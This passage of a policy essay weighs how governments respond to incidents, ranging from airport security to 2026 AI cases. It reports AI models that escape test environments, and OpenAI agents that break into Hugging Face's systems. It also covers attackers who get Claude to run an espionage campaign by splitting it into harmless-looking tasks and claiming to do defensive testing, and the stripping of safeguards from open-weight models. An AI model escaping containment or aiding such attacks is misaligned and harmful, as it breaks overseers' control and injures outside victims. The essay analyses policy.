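| Binding tests of released products only | 0% | 90% | 0 |

The law in the last row may save many lives elsewhere, but enforcing it more strictly would not prevent more escapes from internal tests. The accord can be improved without changing its target, but Congress would need to turn the accord's promises into legal duties, say who inspects the test environments and decide what happens to a company that ignores a warning like the one of 27 June.

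The accord could still do serious harm if it takes the place of such a law. The evidence that it is doing so is mixed so far. The Senate talks had stalled before the signing ceremony, so the accord did not end them, and the bills can be revived. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and opponents of a law can now point to an agreement that covers much of the same ground. Until another incident tests the accord, they can argue that the problem is already under control.

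## Restricting open weights after incidents with closed models

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese open-weight models in the same week that OpenAI admitted its closed models had broken into Hugging Face. Officials had been discussing such measures since 2025, and they justified them mainly by accusing a Chinese company of copying American models rather than by citing the breach. The breach still intensified the argument over open weights. By late November, the government had not banned any open-weight model from general commercial use, although Congress was considering narrower limits.

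### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The same argument had arisen eight months earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, its closed model, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers split the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at a few decision points. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

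Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded on X that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy had fallen for a scare by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect big companies from competitors. LeCun said they were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence".

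Murphy's post had not mentioned open models. Banning them would not have stopped the campaign, because the attackers used Anthropic's own service, through accounts that Anthropic then closed. LeCun was predicting how lobbyists would use the alarm, and his prediction did not come true that winter. Congress passed no AI law in response to the campaign. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, nearly the opposite of what Murphy wanted.

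LeCun's suspicion about lobbying has some support. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites a single anonymous source close to the administration, who said that leading AI labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Dario Amodei wrote in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

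### July 2026 in order

Axios also reports that officials had considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply
- publishing an official advisory about the threat from Chinese AI companies
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach
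- using the department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026, some of those officials had left, and colleagues who saw Chinese AI as a security threat had become more vocal. On 8 July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) described a new push to limit companies' use of Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had not yet announced Kimi K3, the model that later drew most of the attention.

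| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Two House committee chairmen announce an investigation of Chinese AI models |
| 8 July | Press reports describe plans to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3; Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown intruder |
| 20 July | Axios reports that the administration may ban leading Chinese models |
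| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models carried out the attack |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model |
| 24 July | Technology companies publish a letter defending open weights |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

OpenAI's admission therefore cannot have started the push for a ban. Axios mentions "fresh cybersecurity fears" as one reason for the push, and some officials may have been thinking of the attack that Hugging Face had already disclosed. But on 20 July the public did not know that closed American models were responsible.

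In public, officials mostly talked about intellectual property. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He also defended ordinary distillation and open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

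OpenAI's admission then gave both sides of the open-weight debate a new example. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that many people saw the breach as a preview of what open models would soon be able to do. Nvidia, which led a new alliance for open-source security tools, concluded instead that defenders need models they can run themselves. The companies behind the industry's letter had reason to worry about both the breach and K3. Perrigo presents the letter as an attempt to prevent a crackdown after the breach, while Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to K3.

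Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* counts 179 companies that signed the letter. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. OpenAI's signature was notable because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign.

### Distillation

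In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects its responses and adjusts the student's parameters until the student gives similar answers. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, because the student learns from the results of the teacher's training. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

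The dispute is about copying another company's model without permission. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built a platform for evading detection and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

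The claim that Moonshot built K3 by copying Fable is doubtful. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said Fable "likely had no impact" because of the timing. The June export order had taken Fable offline for more than two weeks, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access before it announced K3. A developer might use copied answers in the last stage of training, but less than three weeks is little time to collect many. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reports that even Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance.

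Even if the allegation is true, open weights were not the means of copying. Moonshot could have distilled Fable and kept K3 closed, and a company can publish a model's weights without having copied anyone. Stout mainly argues that the copying happens through the closed model's own service, where the developer can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions. On this view, restricting open models would protect closed developers from the results of their weak security and give them less reason to improve it.

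Policing the service is harder than Stout suggests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, compares it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". But Anthropic has made progress with controls it introduced in October, which Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Users can no longer alter earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, and a two-stage system looks for bulk copying. Anthropic says the measures cut the amount of reasoning that copiers can extract by 90% to 99%, and that the system flags less than 0.1% of innocent use.

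A detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which are used to copy the model, and a detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. A company that bans every flagged account will ban 900 copiers and 999 innocent customers. Anthropic acknowledges harm to legitimate users and warns that copiers will move to less protected services unless other companies adopt similar defences.

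Supporters of a ban can argue that keeping a copied model off the American market reduces the reward for copying, much as seizing counterfeit goods does. Just Security points out that the International Trade Commission can already exclude products that infringe patents or copyrights or use stolen trade secrets. A company would have to prove its case there, which seems a better test than an official's post on X. The legal claim is uncertain, though. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest theory in most cases, but terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them.

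### The case against restricting open weights

Closed models carried out both the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach. Keeping their weights secret did not prevent either incident, because the attackers in the espionage campaign used the developer's service, and OpenAI itself was running the models in the Hugging Face breach. The similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta also involved closed models. Open models can have the same problem, however. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites security researchers who say that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems.

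An open-weight model also helped the victim, Hugging Face, investigate the attack. Closed models had blocked its analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish its samples of attack commands and malicious code from a real attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's account, which Uren quotes, the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, reconstructing their order, listing the credentials the intruder had touched and separating real damage from decoys.

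If the government had banned American companies from using Chinese models, OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would have lost the Chinese model it used to investigate the attack. A good American open model could have done the same job, and so could a closed model with special access for verified security teams. Mishcon de Reya favours such access for professionals. But Hugging Face also wanted to keep attack data and credentials off other companies' servers, which is easier with a model it can run itself.

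Many businesses use open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt to a company's needs. Researchers can also study and modify them in ways that closed developers do not allow. The three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Kyle Chan told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A rule against Chinese models would therefore remove many of the most useful open models, even if openness was not one of its criteria.

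### The case for restricting them

Supporters of restrictions worry more about what open models will soon be able to do than about what they did in July. Uren cites a July report from the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the ability tested. The report compared Chinese models released in mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.

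The gap between open and closed models varies between tasks. K3 placed between first and third on three independent rankings, but British and American government testers found that its hacking skills were well below those of other leading models. A good score for designing websites is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a company's systems. For deciding when an open model is dangerous, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the model's overall rank.

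That gap has also narrowed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that in September the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

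Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. The House report says this costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and MacCarthy says it can sometimes take only minutes. MacCarthy describes a modified Chinese model that answered a request for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. The developer cannot undo this or recall the copies. Anthropic took Fable offline within hours of the June order, but Moonshot could not do the same with K3 after 27 July.

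Attackers can get past the safeguards on closed models too, as the espionage campaign showed. But the developer of a closed model can notice the abuse and shut the account, so an attacker has to get past the developer repeatedly. Someone who has downloaded an open model needs to remove its safeguards only once.

South Korea may provide an example of the harm. Intruders breached several of its largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had downloaded that model, no developer could have cut off access during the attack. If the tool sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, the company could have closed the account, and the case would be more like the misuse of Claude than the misuse of open weights.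 In either case, a ban on American companies would not have applied to an attacker in another country.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei agrees with much of this argument but rejects a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He says such a government could train its model in secret, so it makes no difference whether the model is open or whether American companies use it. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of this. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

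He instead proposes stricter controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological abilities as well as alignment problems. Less capable models, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Testing before release matters more for an open model because nobody can withdraw it later. Testers should first try to remove its safeguards, since some users certainly will. For a closed model, testers need to know how well the safeguards hold up in the developer's service. The same standard for acceptable risk could therefore require different tests for open and closed models.

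Amodei's company would benefit from some of these measures. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting small developers is the right answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but says AI labs should not set the threshold alone. A threshold just above what most startups can build would exempt them, while a lower one could stop small teams from publishing useful models.

By August, the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models, which MacCarthy attributes partly to the industry's campaign. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to exempt version 1.2 from review when Meta could no longer control it after release. Exempting models because they are open has the same fault as banning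 them for that reason, since openness does not determine what a model can do.

### What a ban could reach

Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List restricts what American firms can supply to it, but Stout explains that a listing does not stop Americans from downloading its published models. Z.ai, for example, was already on the list when Hugging Face used its model in July. A listing can still hurt a developer by cutting off American chips and services, and it may frighten customers away.

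The other legal routes have limits too. Export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain. The president can restrict foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the law exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that a free model file also qualifies. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to stand up better in court. For example, the government could stop its contractors from using certain models or prohibit companies from selling services based on them, as it did with software from the Russian firm Kaspersky.

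A ban would work best against companies that host the files or rent out computers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to run the full model therefore need to rent servers. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach American cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face, making dangerous models harder to get even if copies remained elsewhere.

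That would stop some careless or poorly equipped criminals, but it would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service or a gang that rents servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that enforcement outside the United States requires international cooperation, especially with China. Smaller models may also come to match K3's abilities and run on cheaper machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a model is published, controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

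A ban would also have to cover modified versions. A user can rename a model, train it further or combine it with another, and the result may not be recognisable as Chinese. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a recent product on a Moonshot model. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, but officials would have to decide how much of the original must remain for a model to count. They would face the same trade-off as the drafters of Britain's ban on dog types.

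### From a possible ban to the House report

According to Zhou, the administration had not added any more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Congress was working on limits to government use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and name companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

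In November, officials were considering a rule that would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the rule as a way to discourage the use of such models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

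The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November, hours after Trump returned from meeting Xi Jinping. They had begun their investigation in April, before K3 and the breach. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already named unauthorised distillation as a concern. The final report added evidence on why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had adopted Chinese models.

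*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a record of the AI components in each product, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models for federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen want more American open models and did not ask Congress to ban open weights in general.

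The chairmen mainly compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that Chinese AI will be even harder to remove, because nobody can easily trace a model through all the products that contain it.

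The comparison is useful for government systems, where a hidden flaw in a model could do serious damage. It is weaker as a warning about prices. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing restricts later versions, and Stout doubts that a developer can raise prices enough to recover its losses after giving a model away. But the chairmen report that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so companies that need the next version may have to pay more for it.

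| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Four measures considered in 2025 | Dropped that year |
| General ban on leading Chinese models | Possible in July 2026; not adopted |
| New Entity List designations over distillation | Threatened in July; none by mid-October |
| Voluntary federal safety review | Adopted by August; apparently excludes open models |
| Anthropic's controls on distillation | In use since October |
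| China FIREWALL Act and Section 1651 | Proposed; not law by mid-October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| House chairmen's 12 recommendations | Published on 20 November |

As an alternative to restrictions, Congress was also considering legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This would give companies another choice, but a dangerous American open model would be as hard to recall as a Chinese one.

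### The two tests

A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented the espionage campaign or the Hugging Face breach, because neither attack depended on them. It would not have stopped the alleged distillation either. This objection does not apply in the same way to a narrow rule on government contracts, because that rule addresses dependence and hidden flaws, which neither attack revealed.

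The risk test depends on a forecast that open-weight models will soon be able to do what OpenAI's closed models did in July, before likely victims have improved their defences. Counting the British estimate of four to seven months from July, an open model would match GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and February 2027. Matching the more capable prototype that did most of the damage would take longer. The September result for Zhipu's model supports the forecast, but K3's weak hacking results suggest that highly ranked open models are not all equally dangerous.

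The forecast could also fail if Chinese developers fall further behind. Amodei expects strict chip controls and action against distillation to slow them down. Defenders could also repair their systems quickly enough that an old attack no longer works by the time open models can carry it out.

An American ban can be ineffective even if the forecast behind it is accurate. In the first section's invented example, harm from open-weight misuse grows to 50 units a year, and a rule removes 80% of it, or 40 units. But if the ban reaches only a tenth of the dangerous users and removes 80% of the harm those users cause, it prevents just 4 units. The rival rule on developers' tests prevents 18. Harm from open models would have to reach 225 units a year for the ban to prevent as much.

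| Share of the harm within the ban's reach | Units saved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 40 |

If controls on cloud companies and cooperation with other countries allowed the ban to reach half of the harm, it would save 20 units and slightly outperform the testing rule. Its supporters therefore have to show both that open models will become dangerous and that the ban would reach the attackers.

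A model is much easier to control before its developer publishes the weights, but controlling Chinese models at that stage requires help from Beijing. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on tests for biological weapons because it would also suffer from a pandemic. Uren reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its own companies' open-weight models, partly because it may not want powerful hacking tools circulating freely either. Such controls could stop new weights from getting out, which an American ban on using them could not.

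## Why rules miss the cause, and what it costs

The table applies the five questions to all seven cases.

| Case | Main causes | Rule and lever | Would it have prevented the event? | Does it lower the risk revealed? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security after 2001 | Unshared watchlists, permitted knives, crews trained to comply, weak doors | Locked cockpit doors, air marshals, federal screeners | Doors only with new crew instructions; federal screeners no | Doors yes; marshals barely; screening uncertain | Money, queues, some extra road deaths |
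| 1962 drug law | An unsupervised "trial" of thalidomide on about 20,000 patients | Proof of efficacy; tighter rules on trials | Efficacy rule no; trial rules possibly | Efficacy rule only by causing delay; trial rules yes | Fewer and later new drugs |
| British dog bans | Strong dogs, poor training and supervision | Bans on types of dog | Probably, if owners had obeyed | Little sign of it in the totals | Kennels, vets' bills, limits on harmless dogs |
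| Chatbot laws | Disputed; safeguards that weaken in long conversations are the best documented | SB 243: reminders and referrals. Adam's Law: limits on time, memory and flattery | SB 243 probably not; Adam's Law possibly | SB 243 a little; Adam's Law more, mainly for children | Less access to useful tools |
| June 2026 export order | A gap in Fable's safeguards | Licences for access by foreigners | No | Indirectly, by pressing Anthropic to make repairs | Customers and defenders lost two models for weeks |
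| Hugging Face breach | Weak isolation, missed warnings, a persistent model | Voluntary accord on developers' internal controls | Only with close compliance | Yes, if companies comply | May take the place of a binding law |
| Open weights | Misuse and escapes of closed models | Ban on leading Chinese open models, considered but not adopted | No | Depends on a forecast and on the ban's reach | Would have removed cheap models and a tool for defenders |

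How well rules address the cause of an incident varies as much between provisions as between cases. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress required locked cockpit doors, which addressed a real weakness, and federal airport screeners, which hardly addressed one.

Provisions written after an incident usually fit it better than those written before. California passed Adam's Law after OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and six companies signed the White House accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The efficacy rule and the proposals against Chinese open models predated the incidents that drew attention to them. Britain is an exception. Its offence of letting any dog get dangerously out of control came from a paper that predated the 1991 attacks by almost a year, yet it addressed owners' conduct more closely than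 the breed ban that the government announced four days after the Bradford attack.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Investigations take months or years, and legislators rarely wait for them. Congress passed its airport security law 32 months before the 9/11 Commission reported. A starker example comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*: the government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the Commission. Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns:

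1. Policy changes abruptly with little or no investigation, as with the Patriot Act of 2001.
2. An incomplete investigation states the obvious or protects officials, as with the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
3. An investigation and a policy change both happen but have little to do with each other, as with the Department of Homeland Security.
4. A thorough investigation leads to no change, as after some aviation accidents.
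5. A thorough investigation leads to changes based on its findings. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, for example, NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely.

Britain's 1991 ban belongs to the first pattern. Ministers announced it without knowing what share of the country's dogs were pit bulls.

Researchers had linked thalidomide to birth defects almost a year before Congress voted on the 1962 drug law, so haste does not explain why the best-known part of the law had nothing to do with those defects. In June 2026, officials also knew the problem was a bypass of Fable's safeguards when they wrote an order about foreigners.

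### Proposals already waiting

Kingdon argues that a policy window favours people who already have a proposal. American gun laws allow a statistical test of this, because mass shootings happen in states controlled by different parties. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the yearly number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubles after a mass shooting. They found no significant effect on laws that tighten restrictions, or on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed. Whether looser laws make shootings less deadly is disputed, but the shooting itself evidently does not determine how the law changes.

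Kefauver's drug bill fits this explanation well, as do the bills on testing AI models before release that were ready within a day of OpenAI's disclosure. The White House accord fits it badly, because its wording closely matches the July breach. An old proposal can also address the right problem, as the Montreal Protocol did. Old proposals cause mismatches only when their sponsors designed them for a different problem.

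### Stories that assign blame

The political scientist Deborah Stone uses the term "causal stories" for public accounts of who or what caused a problem. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists Stone's four kinds. In an accidental story, the harm comes from fate or nature and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused it. In a mechanical story, the cause is something that people set up to work in a harmful way, such as a machine or a rigid bureaucracy. In an inadvertent story, the harm is an unforeseen or careless side effect of something people chose to do. Each kind points to a different remedy, so people who want a particular rule have a reason to promote the story that supports it.

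Kenneth Baker, the Home Secretary in 1991, described pit bulls as dogs bred to fight. That is close to a mechanical story, and it makes a ban on the type sound natural. Someone who explained the same attacks with an inadvertent story, about careless owners, would have asked for rules on supervision. In July 2026, American officials told an intentional story, in which a Chinese company secretly copied American models. An intentional story does not fit the Hugging Face breach, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it.

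Causal stories can also shift blame away from powerful people. Birkland's example is the claim that Hurricane Katrina was a disaster because poor residents of New Orleans had chosen to live below sea level.

The thalidomide case is harder to explain this way. Newspapers told of a company that kept pressing a stubborn reviewer to approve a dangerous drug. The story was largely accurate and pointed towards safety testing, but the votes it won for the law also helped to pass a rule about efficacy. Causal stories are easy to find after the fact, because politicians nearly always explain a rule with a story that suits it. In Baker's case, the story and the ban arrived together, so the story may have justified the ban rather than caused it.

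### The urge to act visibly

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that frightening events produce "action bias", a tendency to take precautions that the size of the risk does not justify. They think this happens partly because strong emotion makes people neglect probability. They describe an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

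| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance of each rose 99-fold, the payment rose 18-fold for the penalty but by less than half for the shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report a similar result for arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the resulting cancer vividly, people would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large.

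Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect action bias to be strongest when people can get credit for acting, which gives politicians a reason to prefer measures the public can see. Airport checkpoints are such measures, and so are the notices and break reminders that SB 243 requires.

But fear often leads to no rule at all. Congress passed no AI law after the espionage campaign of November 2025, and the administration did not adopt the ban on Chinese models it was considering in July 2026. The experiments measured what individuals would pay in imaginary situations, and they are better evidence of how much protection frightened people want than of which kind they will choose. Action bias can explain why a government acts, but not why it chooses a particular measure.

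### Powers that already exist

After an incident, officials can use an existing power within days, but passing a law to create a new one may take years. Chatham House, a British think tank, studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create them from scratch.

The export order is the clearest case, because the Commerce Department could restrict who used Fable but could not order Anthropic to repair it. The XL Bully ban is another case, because the 1991 Act already let ministers add types of dog to the banned list, which made a further ban much easier than creating a new system for supervising owners.

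This explanation does not fit the 1962 law, in which Congress gave the FDA new powers. It does not fit the Hugging Face breach either, because the government could have stretched export law again but instead asked companies for voluntary promises.

### Causes that are hard to reach

Sometimes the people or organisations behind an incident are too powerful for a government to reorganise easily. After the 11 September attacks, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, although emergency services had responded reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon. The worst failures were in intelligence, yet the FBI and the CIA stayed outside the department. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that Congress moved FEMA because it was politically weaker and less able to rally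 supporters against the move.

Rules can also miss a cause that lies abroad or in private, where regulators can't easily reach it. An American ban on open-weight models would do little to stop a gang that rents servers abroad. In Britain, police can see whether a dog is muzzled in the street, but not whether a child has been left alone with one at home.

The chatbot cases fit less well. OpenAI and Character.AI are American companies with known addresses and full control of their products, so California could regulate them. But its first law relied on reminders, which are easier to check than flattery or failing safeguards.

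### Iraq

The most extreme response to 11 September was the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, as Birkland notes, but Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used them to argue for the war. Members of the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, had been calling for the overthrow of Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, since the late 1990s. Before the attacks, people with this view were one of several factions in the Bush administration, and Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy.

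Removing Saddam Hussein a year before the September 11 attacks would not have stopped any of the hijackers. The Bush administration's case for invading Iraq depended on a much broader description of the risk, in which a hostile state might give terrorists chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That description made an invasion that had no connection to the attacks seem relevant to them. Even in those terms the invasion was a mistake, because Iraq turned out not to be producing such weapons.

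Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI catastrophe could have a similar effect. In Shlegeris's account, the attacks brought to power a faction whose general outlook they seemed to confirm. Officials called for war before the public did, and they feared something much larger than a repeat of the attacks. After an extreme case of people misusing AI, power might pass to those who worry mainly about AI systems taking control from humans. They might push through drastic measures that have little to do with the misuse, and might choose or carry out those measures badly.

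Shlegeris claims no expertise on Iraq, and a single war is weak evidence about how governments will treat a new technology. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 produced much milder responses, but none was nearly as shocking as 11 September. A faction can also gain influence without a catastrophe. The push against Chinese models in July 2026 grew partly because some officials who opposed such measures had left.

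Some people who fear an AI takeover do not see regulation that misses an incident's cause as bad news. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a halt to frontier AI development. It cites the invasion of Iraq as a precedent for politicians using a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban would not address the disaster's cause, but neither did the efficacy rule of 1962, and the case for the ban would depend on separate evidence about superintelligence. The essay also describes the opposite reaction. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to move faster to build defences.

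### Do incidents teach?

Rob Bensinger, writing while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, expects an AI disaster to do more harm than good. He argues that good AI policy requires many correct judgements about which systems are dangerous, who should control them and what a rule can enforce, while a disaster mainly changes how afraid people are. Those who misunderstood AI before the disaster will still misunderstand it afterwards, but they will be in a hurry and may write their mistakes into law. Strict rules may also slow down the most careful developers but not the reckless ones.

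Bensinger roughly estimated that a disaster decades before the most dangerous AI would have an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of making the situation much worse and a 3% chance of making it much better. On these figures, a disaster that had a major effect would do harm four times out of five. Bensinger called the figures very unreliable, and they are a guess about attitudes rather than a result from past cases.

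The cases give some support to both sides. The FAA expected hijackers to negotiate because earlier ones had, and the debate in Congress about who should employ screeners did little to correct the agency's assumptions. But the passengers of Flight 93 changed their minds within the hour, once they heard what had happened to the other planes. Their lesson was simple, and their lives depended on it. Legislators need longer; California took 11 months after signing SB 243 to replace weak protections for children with stronger ones, and Britain took 23 years to extend its offence of losing control of a dog to private homes.

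Chatham House is more hopeful than Bensinger about crises, but only under certain conditions. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter bank regulation because every major economy suffered, experts understood how the damage spread, and institutions that could respond already existed. After WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks. COVID-19 was far deadlier but led to few lasting international arrangements, partly because governments disagreed about where it came from and who was to blame.

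*Will there be warning shots?* doubts that AI developers can learn from failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. Nobody can yet trace an AI model's unwanted behaviour to a part in this way. The argument applies to why OpenAI's prototype kept looking for a way out, but much less to the shared service and the missed alerts, which OpenAI did trace. Regulators can learn how to contain a model before anyone fully understands it.

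### Five kinds of cost

When a rule misses an incident's cause, the first consequence is that the risk remains. SB 243 left companies free to offer conversations long enough for their safeguards to weaken. A ban on open-weight models would not have changed developers' test environments. Often nobody notices the remaining risk until the next incident.

A mismatched rule also uses attention and money that could have gone elsewhere. According to Birkland, the focus on terrorism after 2001 weakened American preparation for natural disasters. Some smaller cities had plenty of money for counterterrorism equipment, while New York and Washington wanted more. When Katrina struck in 2005, critics said the old FEMA would have coped better. The Bush administration replied that the storm would have overwhelmed anyone. The attacks were only part of the reason for FEMA's decline, since the administration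 had already cancelled the agency's main programme for preventing disaster damage earlier in 2001.

False reassurance is harder to measure. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland warns that levees and dams can give people a false sense of security about floods. SB 243's yearly reports could have a similar effect, because they count crisis referrals but not failed safeguards. But reassurance is not always false. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police, who calm the public even if patrol cars catch more criminals.

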